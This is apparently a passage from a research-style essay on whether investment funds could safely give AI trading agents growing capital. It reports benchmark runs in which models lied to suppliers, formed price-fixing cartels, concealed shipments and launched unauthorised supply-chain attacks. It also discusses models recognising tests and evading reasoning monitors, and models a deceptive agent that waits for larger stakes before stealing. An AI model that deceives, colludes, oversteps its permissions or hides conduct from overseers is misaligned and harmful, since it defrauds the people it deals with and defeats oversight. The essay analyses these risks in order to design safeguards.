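In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, well ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

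By September, a wider range of models had taken the test. The balances in this table are from runs in which a model operated a vending machine alone, but some of the misconduct, including all the cartels, happened in the Arena. The description of Opus 5's conduct is based partly on TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
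|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refund complaints and joined cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

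All five made large profits, so no stop based on the year's result would have closed any of them. If a fund had divided its capital among them in proportion to these balances, about three-quarters would have gone to models that had lied.

The lies also seem to have improved the financial results. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda and told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The competitor matched the invented price, about a quarter less than Opus 5.5 had been paying. A risk office that saw only the accounts would have seen the lower cost as an improvement. Andon Labs counted a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

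However, GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so the results don't show that misconduct is the best way to make money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, but earned less in Vending-Bench 2 than the older Opus 4.7. An agent's profit, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to its conduct.

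A loss rule could punish the better-behaved agent. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices at times but showed none of the deception seen in other recent Claude models. It also earned much less than its predecessors, mainly because it fell for scams, negotiated badly and left its machine half empty. Honesty didn't cause most of those problems, but a fund that moved capital toward the higher earner would have moved it from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7, which had used deceptive business practices.

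A model that lies in a simulation would not necessarily lie at a fund. If it has orders to do whatever it takes in an obvious game, it may treat lying as part of the game, as poker players treat bluffing. A fund could give stricter instructions, and the GPT-4 experiment suggests that these would help. They may not be enough, because a model can know that something is wrong and still find an excuse for it. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement on the grounds that it could pass as "market stabilization".

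Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Based on one evaluation, Andon Labs cautiously speculates that the model's boundaries depended more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it did. If that is right, the remaining misconduct would be the kind that a profit-and-loss record is least likely to reveal.

Trading algorithms can also profit at others' expense without lying to anyone. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They simulated a market in which several traders with private information used simple algorithms that learn by trial and error. Such traders make the most as a group if they all trade cautiously, because aggressive trading moves the price and reveals their information. But each trader would individually gain by trading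 more.

The algorithms learned to hold back anyway and earned more than they would have in competition. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen:

- In fairly calm markets, each algorithm traded gently as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same, and traded aggressively for a while when prices suggested that one had cheated.
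- In noisier markets, the algorithms tried aggressive trading, lost money through bad luck and rarely tried it again. Since they all made this mistake, they all ended up trading gently.

The second mechanism resembles a fund that dismisses a skilled manager after an unlucky loss and never learns that it was wrong. In the simulation, that error raised the algorithms' profits at the expense of investors who traded at less accurate prices, so a drawdown stop applied to each algorithm would not have caught it. The algorithms were not language models, and a simulated market leaves out regulators and new competitors, so the size of the effect in real markets is unknown.

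In the real world, misconduct can still cause losses through fines, lawsuits and suppliers who refuse further business. But this usually takes years. The SEC charged Jian Wu nearly four years after he allegedly began changing Two Sigma's models. An agent that behaved the same way would probably be out of service long before its misconduct cost the fund money.

This delay exists for human traders too. Firms rely on compliance staff rather than the loss limit to deal with it, and a trader who breaks the law risks a career and possibly prison. Shajari points out that agents don't inherently respond to career or reputational incentives, so these threats won't necessarily make them careful. Of the five conditions, this one probably causes the most trouble with existing agents, because it fails even if the agent has no hidden plan.

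### Small stakes and large ones

Staged allocation assumes that a trader who behaves well with $100m will behave well with $1bn. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) examines when this assumption fails. In his model, one side has information and the other must decide whether to act on it. The informed side may be a friend, who wants the same outcome, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The two sides meet repeatedly, and some meetings matter much more than others.

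After each meeting, the listener finds out whether the information was true. An enemy that lies reveals itself and loses its influence, so it has a reason to tell the truth when little is at stake. Each true report makes the listener trust the next one more. The enemy lies when a decision is important enough to justify losing its reputation. At the last meeting it has no further use for its reputation, so it lies then if it hasn't already.

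In Sobel's model, an enemy's early record can look exactly like a friend's, and a longer honest record only leads the listener to rely on the enemy for something bigger. Selling insurance can produce a similar record by accident, but the loss then comes at a random time, whereas Sobel's enemy will choose a time when the stakes are high.

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) examines what two wary partners can do about this. Each partner can betray the other at any time for a gain that depends on the current stakes. Watson shows that two trustworthy partners can still cooperate, however suspicious they are at first, if they start small enough and raise the stakes gradually. In his earlier *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), the partners still start small even though they may change the schedule for raising the stakes as they go.

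Starting small limits the damage from an early betrayal, but whether it exposes a bad partner also depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose an agent means to take all the money it controls, once. It can do so now or wait a year for a larger allocation, at the risk of losing its book for some other reason in the meantime. It gains by waiting if:

chance of keeping the book for another year × growth of the allocation > 1

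Here growth is next year's allocation divided by this year's.

| Yearly increase in allocation | The agent waits if its chance of keeping the book is above | Years to grow from $100m to $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 24 |
| 25% | 80% | 10 |
| 50% | 67% | 6 |
| 100% | 50% | 3 |

At Millennium's reported turnover, the chance of keeping a book for another year is about 80% to 85%. At those odds, a dishonest agent whose allocation grows by 10% a year would do better to abuse it at once, while it is still small, but one whose allocation doubles every year would do better to wait. A fund could therefore screen out dishonest agents by raising allocations very slowly, but a trustworthy agent would then need 24 years to reach $1bn, and no model will be in use for that long.

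Rapid replacement would expose an untrustworthy agent early, because an agent that expects the firm to retire it in six months has little to gain from next year's allocation. This assumes that the agent pursues only what it can take itself. If the next version inherits the allocation and has the same goals, the current one can leave the betrayal to its successor. But an announced retirement date also creates Sobel's last meeting, when good behaviour no longer brings any reward.

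Performance-based allocation does not correct for bad aims, because it gives the most capital to the most profitable agent whatever that agent intends to do with it. Suppose one agent in 100 is strategic, meaning it behaves well to gain resources it will use for other ends. Suppose also that an ordinary agent has an 85% chance of passing each yearly review, and a strategic one has a 95% chance because it takes more care to look good. After five reviews, strategic agents make up 1.7% of those that remain, up from 1%. The increase is small, but a screening process should reduce their share, and this one also gives the survivors more capital.

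Nobody seems to have shown that an existing agent has planned a betrayal of this kind with a fund's money. The agents that misbehaved in Vending-Bench don't seem to have waited for larger stakes. Opus 5.5 told the lie about soda prices on the sixth day of a run, when its business was still tiny. A small trial would have exposed that agent immediately if somebody had read its emails. Firms can read everything an agent writes, including some of its reasoning, which they can rarely do with a trader.

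An agent that behaves well in one setting may still behave badly in another. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in Vending-Bench and did so honestly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model in a simulated cybersecurity exercise, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets it had no permission to touch. It created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs.

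AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, so the figure measures what the model attempts rather than what the released product would do. Even so, a fund that promoted GPT-6 Astra for its clean record as a shopkeeper would have learned little about how the model acts with different tools. Staged allocation changes how much money an agent controls, and more money often comes with access to more markets and systems.

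Tests are also less informative when a model can recognise them. Help Net Security reports that AISI named this as the main limitation of its results, since GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. According to OpenAI's documentation, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests. The blogger thezvi quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, along with a second finding that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If that trend continues, firms will lose part of their advantage in supervising agents.

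An agent that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so it may behave better where real people would lose money. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it, so it could behave worse where it expects nobody to check. Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing. A fund can work with an agent deterred by punishment, as it does with many people, but it must keep the chance of detection high as the agent's allocation grows.

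A small live account avoids part of this problem because there is no simulation for the agent to notice. But an agent that wants to wait for higher stakes can still tell from its account balance that the stakes are low.

An agent can also exaggerate in order to gain freedom, without any plan to betray. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that reports how confident it is and may act alone if its confidence is above a threshold. The agent's reward has two parts:

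reward = calibration weight × accuracy of the stated confidence + autonomy weight × chance of approval × value of the task

Suppose a trade has a 70% chance of success and the agent must report at least 80% to get approval. If accuracy is measured by squared error, claiming 80% instead of 70% adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the agent's expected error. If approval is worth 0.05 on the same scale, the agent gains by exaggerating. It would report exactly 80% for any trade with a true chance of success between about 58% and 80%.

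The firm can detect exaggerated claims by comparing them with results, but this takes many trades. If an agent claims an 80% chance of success and the true figure is 70%, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 85 trades. If the true figure is 75%, it takes about 300. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sharp threshold is the best rule for the overseer even though it causes the exaggeration. Their experiments with three families of language models found the predicted exaggeration.

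Portfolio managers have a similar motive when they ask for extra capital, so Citadel has senior executives question their research. For AI agents, the result is a reason not to let an agent's own confidence determine how much it controls.

### Agents that can pay

If an agent can do nothing but trade in the fund's accounts, the last condition holds about as well as it does for a portfolio manager. Losses can still run past the threshold, but the firm can block the agent's orders and sell its positions.

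Mistakenly stopping an agent is much easier to reverse than mistakenly dismissing a portfolio manager, at least while the provider still offers the model. The fund can store the agent with its prompt and memory and, as ContestTrade does, keep scoring its trades without giving it money.

The condition fails when an agent can send money. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 4.8 paid a supplier over $9,000 for a "membership", 18 times the $500 the business started with. Across its runs, Opus 4.8 wired about thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. The older GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before it had an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business.

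A drawdown stop needs time to work. A 7.5% loss on the example $1bn book is about 24 times its ordinary daily volatility, so the risk office will usually see the loss build over days or weeks. An agent with a $10,000 balance reaches the same percentage after losing $750, and a single $9,000 payment to a fraudster would take its loss from zero to 90% before the stop could act. The only firm limit on what an agent that makes payments can lose is therefore the amount of money it can reach.

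That limit has been small in real deployments. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal gave an agent a starting balance of $1,000 to run a large vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices. Futurism reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Starting small worked well here because it kept the losses low. A 5% threshold, or $50, would have helped much less, because a single games console could have cost several times that amount.

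Payments are also harder to undo than trades. A fund that sells a bad position gets back whatever the position is still worth. A fraudulent supplier that receives a payment has a strong incentive to move the money elsewhere, and most cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible by design. Banks can sometimes recall a payment if the firm notices the problem and reports it quickly.

An agent could also cause harm that doesn't appear as a loss in its account. GPT-6 Astra put malicious code into simulated open-source software. Had the software been real, the code would have harmed its users. Their losses could far exceed the agent's allocated capital, and the fund might be liable for them. Closing the agent's book would protect the money still in it but would not remove the code from users' computers.

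## How would staged capital for AI agents have to be designed?

Several researchers have proposed ways to give an AI agent more authority as its record improves. Most of their rules govern what an agent may do without approval, not how much money it may hold, and none was published with a test on an agent that controlled real capital. But the rules address weaknesses that a scheme for allocating capital would also have.

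### Limits that follow reputation

The proposal closest to a fund's staged allocation is graduated authority, from Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). An agent with a poor reputation, meaning a poor verifiable history of past work, faces mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while one with a high reputation works with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, a "circuit breaker" immediately cancels its permissions, including any it has passed on to other agents.

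Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiment, and they give no figures for the caps or the score. They note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A trading agent could do much the same by holding government bonds for two years and then asking for a larger book. Tomašev and colleagues suggest scoring both an agent's results and how it reaches them.

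Reputation is even less reliable when strangers supply it. On some public blockchains, AI agents can register and rate one another. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a study of these registries in which a single top rating, which cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents to submit, lifted the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold. A fund avoids this problem by keeping its own record of every trade.

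Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the money at risk instead of trying to make the scores reliable. In their system, each agent limits how much money it will trust another with, and a payment must fit within the unused limits along a path from payer to recipient. Suppose honest agents have only two links to a fraudster, each with a limit of $10. Even if the fraudster creates a thousand false identities that vouch for one another, honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk with all of them combined.

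In a test on a network built from 2026 transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, a prototype kept the possible loss within the limit with up to 10,000 false identities. The system protects buyers from dishonest sellers, so it wouldn't directly govern a fund's own agents. But a fund could use the same idea to set one combined limit for all copies of a model.

### Slow to promote, quick to restrict

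Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a policy that withdraws authority faster than it grants it. The policy has six levels of authority and a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each level corresponds to a range of scores. An agent moves up one level after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current range. It moves down immediately if its score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings.

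An agent with a score of 0.62 might hold level three. If the score drops to 0.31 in one step, the agent immediately falls to level one. If the score instead falls by 0.03 at a time to 0.32, the agent keeps level three because no single drop was large enough to trigger a demotion.

Shihab and colleagues measured how much this matters in 100 simulated histories, each with a decline lasting 20 readings. They compared the policy with a symmetric one that needs three consecutive readings to move an agent in either direction. The table shows the average number of those 20 readings at which the agent held more authority than its score justified.

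| How quickly the score fell | Fast restriction | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 readings | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 readings | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 readings | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The fast policy was much better in a sudden decline and much worse in a gradual one. DeepMind's circuit breaker could have the same weakness, since it also responds to a sudden drop. A drawdown stop doesn't have this weakness, because it adds up small losses however slowly they occur. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger based on the level of the score, but haven't tested one. Their histories were synthetic and involved no actual agent.

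Promotion also needs a rule for what counts as good evidence. *The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja (2026) of the AI company Pheo, bases promotion on how often a person has to correct the agent's work. The correction rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. Software demotes the agent automatically if quality falls.

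A low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional checks. Their rule requires an agent's correction rate to fall before promotion, so read literally, it would never promote a flawless agent, whose rate starts at zero. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and measured output quality, not whether the rule promoted the right agents.

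For regulated finance, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) specifies that no agent gains authority automatically. Any increase in authority needs documented human approval, evidence from stress tests and an expiry date, after which the agent must qualify again.

### Trust in one skill and one configuration

A good trader isn't necessarily a safe person to put in charge of payments. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, therefore attach trust to each of an agent's skills instead of to the agent as a whole. They call this a trust gradient, and it has four levels:

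- **Shadow:** the agent drafts an action but never carries it out.
- **Assist:** a person approves each action first.
- **Autonomous-sampled:** the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample.
- **Full:** the agent acts alone and auditors review its work afterwards.

Under Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, a sales agent could have full authority to assess potential customers but be allowed only to draft contracts. Software may lower the agent's level of authority for a skill after a serious failure, but only a person may raise it. Larsen and Moghaddam don't specify how results should otherwise change the level, which funds decide with loss thresholds. They haven't tested the scheme, and they say their wider system is unsuitable for algorithmic trading or payment routing, where speed matters too much.

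If an agent earns trust separately for each skill, each decision rests on weaker evidence. Suppose an agent's Sharpe ratio of 1 comes from four equally good, independent skills. Each skill then has a ratio of only 0.5, and reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 would take 16 years for one skill, compared with four years for the agent as a whole.

Sampling is also better at catching repeated actions than single ones. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of actions will almost certainly notice something the agent does 100 times, but has a 95% chance of missing something it does once, such as emptying an account.

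Larsen and Moghaddam put the final check in software outside the model, so an agent can't get past it by being persuasive. But the check covers only whether the agent may use a skill, not how the agent uses it. An agent with permission to pay suppliers would pass whether it was sending $100 to a real supplier or $100,000 to a fraudulent one.

Under a system of *autonomy certificates*, an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer changed any of these, the certificate would need renewing, though renewal could be quicker for a minor change. But it's hard to know in advance which changes are minor. In DXRG's second fleet, even a contract's position in a displayed list affected what the agents bought.

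A certificate also can't stop an order that was valid when the agent sent it. Shajari's example is an order that waits in a queue while the agent's limit falls. In his system, each approval carries a version number that changes whenever the agent's authority does, so the trading gateway rejects the old order. He tested this with a simulated broker.

ExxonMobil has put a simpler version of these ideas into practice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI systems that the company deliberately runs one level below what they can do. One repairs gaps in drilling data under supervision. The other only advises engineers in oil and gas fields, because its answers are hard to verify and installing wrongly sized equipment underground can't be undone. The paper doesn't report how many errors the restrictions prevented.

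### A design with three tiers

The design below is an illustration that combines these proposals with the loss thresholds reported at multi-manager funds. Nobody seems to have tested it. All the money belongs to the owner, and the agent can't borrow more.

1. The owner measures losses from the book's highest point. Software halves the book at a 5% drawdown and closes it at 7.5%, without waiting for approval. It restores the full size when the book regains its peak.
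2. An agent moves up a tier after making a profit of 10% of the tier's capital, if a person has read a sample of its work and approves.
3. An agent that acts outside its permitted scope loses its capital, even if it made a profit by doing so.
4. All agents that run on the same model share a total limit of $1.6m. If several copies share that money, a combined drawdown of $80,000 pauses all of them.
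5. A new model starts in the first tier.

| Tier | Capital | Loss that halves the book | Loss that closes the book | Profit needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $400,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $1.6m | $80,000 | $120,000 | |

After a stop-out, the agent can keep making simulated trades while someone looks for a fault, and then restart in the first tier.

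### Three agents go through it

Suppose three agents each run a book with 5% volatility. One has no skill, one has a Sharpe ratio of 1, and the third is a strategic agent that trades as well as the second but intends to take the money. As before, the figures measure profit above the risk-free rate and assume that returns follow a bell curve. They also assume that nobody changes the models along the way.

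| Agent | Reaches tier 2 | Reaches tier 3 | Average time to tier 3, if it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 26% | 7% | 6.7 years |
| Skilled | 92% | 85% | 4.5 years |
| Strategic | 92% | 85% | 4.5 years |

The design keeps unskilled agents' drawdowns small. Nearly three-quarters of these agents never leave the first tier, where an agent is stopped when it falls $7,500 from its peak. Across all three tiers, the average drawdown that stops an unskilled agent is about $20,000, compared with $120,000 if the owner had started every agent at $1.6m.

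The skilled agent usually reaches the top tier, but slowly, and has made $50,000 by the time it gets there. The same percentage gains on $1.6m would have been $320,000, so the small tiers have cost the owner $270,000 in profit. The first tier may not pay for its own supervision, because the agent can expect to make at most $5,000 a year there, and two hours a week of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour would cost $5,200.

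The strategic agent's record is as good as the skilled agent's, like the enemy's early record in Sobel's model. Each promotion quadruples the sum it could take, so it gains on average by waiting if its chance of promotion is above 25%, and its chance is 92%. To make it take the money while its allocation is small, the owner would have to keep each increase below about 9%. With the same profit requirement for each step, a skilled agent would then need 33 promotions and about 75 years to reach $1.6m.

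The damage the strategic agent can do at the top allocation depends on what it can access. If it only trades badly, the software closes the book when losses reach about $120,000. But if it can transfer funds, it can take the whole $1.6m in one payment, before any drawdown threshold can act.

Blocking transfers helps a great deal, but the agent could still buy worthless tokens from an accomplice. If no position may exceed 3% of the book, the first purchase loses $48,000. The second brings the loss to $96,000, which triggers the halving of the book and therefore of the position limit. A third purchase loses $24,000, and the software closes the book at a total loss of exactly $120,000. But these limits work only if the software values each token correctly before it allows the next purchase. If it uses the last traded price, which the accomplice set, it will record no loss. The owner can reduce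 this risk by restricting the agent to widely traded assets.

Another possible defence is to require the agent's operator to put up a deposit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning from its reputation or exploit it through one act of misconduct and start again under a new identity. The cheaper it is to start again, the less its reputation restrains it. A deposit that the operator forfeits for misconduct makes misconduct less attractive but also raises the cost of honest work.

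That cost could be too high here. A deposit that covered the top tier in full would be $1.6m. If tying up that money costs the operator 5% a year, that comes to $80,000, which is all that a skilled agent at full size would be expected to earn in a year. A deposit wouldn't help within a fund that runs its own agents, because the fund would only be paying itself.

### What the promotion rule costs

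The owner can shorten the wait by requiring less profit before each promotion, but then more unskilled agents will be promoted by luck. The last column of this table assumes that one candidate in ten is skilled and the rest have no skill.

| Profit needed at each tier | Skilled agents that reach the top | Unskilled agents that reach the top | Average wait for a skilled agent | Share of top-tier agents without skill |
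|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 26% | 2.3 years | 72% |
| 10% | 85% | 7% | 4.5 years | 42% |
| 15% | 78% | 2% | 6.8 years | 17% |

Even with the 10% rule, two in five agents at the top would be there by luck. The trading trials suggest that many candidates may do worse than an agent with no skill, which makes the problem easier because an agent with a Sharpe ratio of −0.5 has only about a 0.3% chance of reaching the top.

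The rule doesn't solve the problem of agents that look skilled by selling insurance. The imitator in the earlier example, which makes 5% in a quiet year, has about a 66% chance of reaching the top tier, which takes it four years. When the 45% loss comes, the agent loses $720,000 at once, six times the loss at which its book should have closed. The owner would need a separate limit on stress losses, as Citadel has.

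### What the stops and the scope rule cost

The stops also sometimes hit skilled agents. A skilled agent that reaches the top tier would be wrongly stopped out only about once in 28 years on average, but it would then have to start again from the bottom. The halving at 5% costs more over time, because a skilled agent spends about two-fifths of its time at half size, which lowers its expected profit in the top tier from $80,000 to about $63,000 a year. In return, the stops protect the owner from gradual losses, but not from sudden jumps in price.

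Drawdown stops would miss profitable misconduct. To deal with it, a firm could remove agents that breach their scope, much as Millennium reportedly dismissed John Curtice for taking too much risk. The scope could cover which assets an agent may trade, which accounts it may use, and a requirement to tell its reviewers the truth.

A strict rule will remove some good agents too. If otherwise reliable agents each have a 1% chance per month of misreading an instruction and breaking a limit, the owner would remove about two in five of them before they reached the top tier. Software that blocks forbidden orders would prevent most of the harm from these errors. The owner could then pause an agent after a blocked order, check whether the instruction was unclear, and reserve permanent removal for agents that hide what they did.

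The rule can't punish a breach that nobody notices, and it doesn't cover harmful conduct that the owner forgot to forbid. It could also teach an agent that learns from experience to conceal its breaches, so the owner shouldn't rely on the agent's own reports.

### What the limits on models cost

Without a joint limit, ten copies of one model could each reach the top tier and together control $16m. A single flaw, or an instruction hidden in a web page that all of them read, could then put the whole amount at risk. The joint limit caps the amount at risk at $1.6m. But if the copies traded independently, the owner would give up nine-tenths of the possible profit.

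The combined stop can also pause good agents. Suppose four skilled copies each run a $400,000 book. Ignoring the individual cuts, they will reach a combined drawdown of $80,000 about once every six years on average if the correlation between their results is 0.5. If their results are uncorrelated, it will take more than 300 years. A combined loss is therefore good evidence that the copies share a weakness, but only if they had seemed independent before.

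This rule doesn't cover different models that make the same mistake, or copies of the same model that other funds run.

Requiring each new model to requalify is the most expensive rule. If the owner replaces the model every six months, a skilled agent has only about a 3% chance of earning the 10% it needs to leave the first tier before it is replaced, so almost all agents, even skilled ones, would stay at $100,000. With a year between replacements, the chance is still less than one in four.

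The owner could keep an old model in service for longer, if its provider allowed it, but would then miss any improvements. Or the new version could start at its predecessor's tier after passing tests of its conduct. Such tests are quick to run, but they wouldn't show that the new version can make money. Whatever the design's rules, the owner has to wait for evidence about each version or trust it with little evidence.

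### How large the top tier can be

Every rule except the tier's cap depends on someone valuing the positions correctly, keeping the stops running and noticing a breach. The cap limits the loss even when the stops fail, as they did at Hygentra and DXRG, as long as the agent can't reach any other money.

The cap must therefore include all the money and credit the agent can reach, not just the balance of one account. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a hard budget that an agent can't exceed, and it defines the agent's real authority as whatever both the owner's system and outside parties permit. By that definition, a bank that refuses to send money to a new recipient is part of the control. Short sales need separate limits because a share's price can rise without limit, so the loss can exceed the money in the account. Harm to other people can also exceed that amount.

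At the top tier, theft of the $1.6m would cost the owner about 25 years of a skilled agent's expected profit. If agents stay in that tier for a year, the owner profits on average only if fewer than about one in 26 steals the money. Nobody can yet estimate well what fraction of agents would steal, so the tier's cap must be a sum the owner can afford to lose entirely.

This makes the allocation much smaller. An owner who can bear a loss of $120,000 might give a human trader $1.6m and rely on the 7.5% stop, because the trader can't transfer the money out of the account. If an AI agent can transfer it out, the same owner should give the agent no more than $120,000. A skilled agent would then be expected to make less than $5,000 a year, instead of about $63,000.
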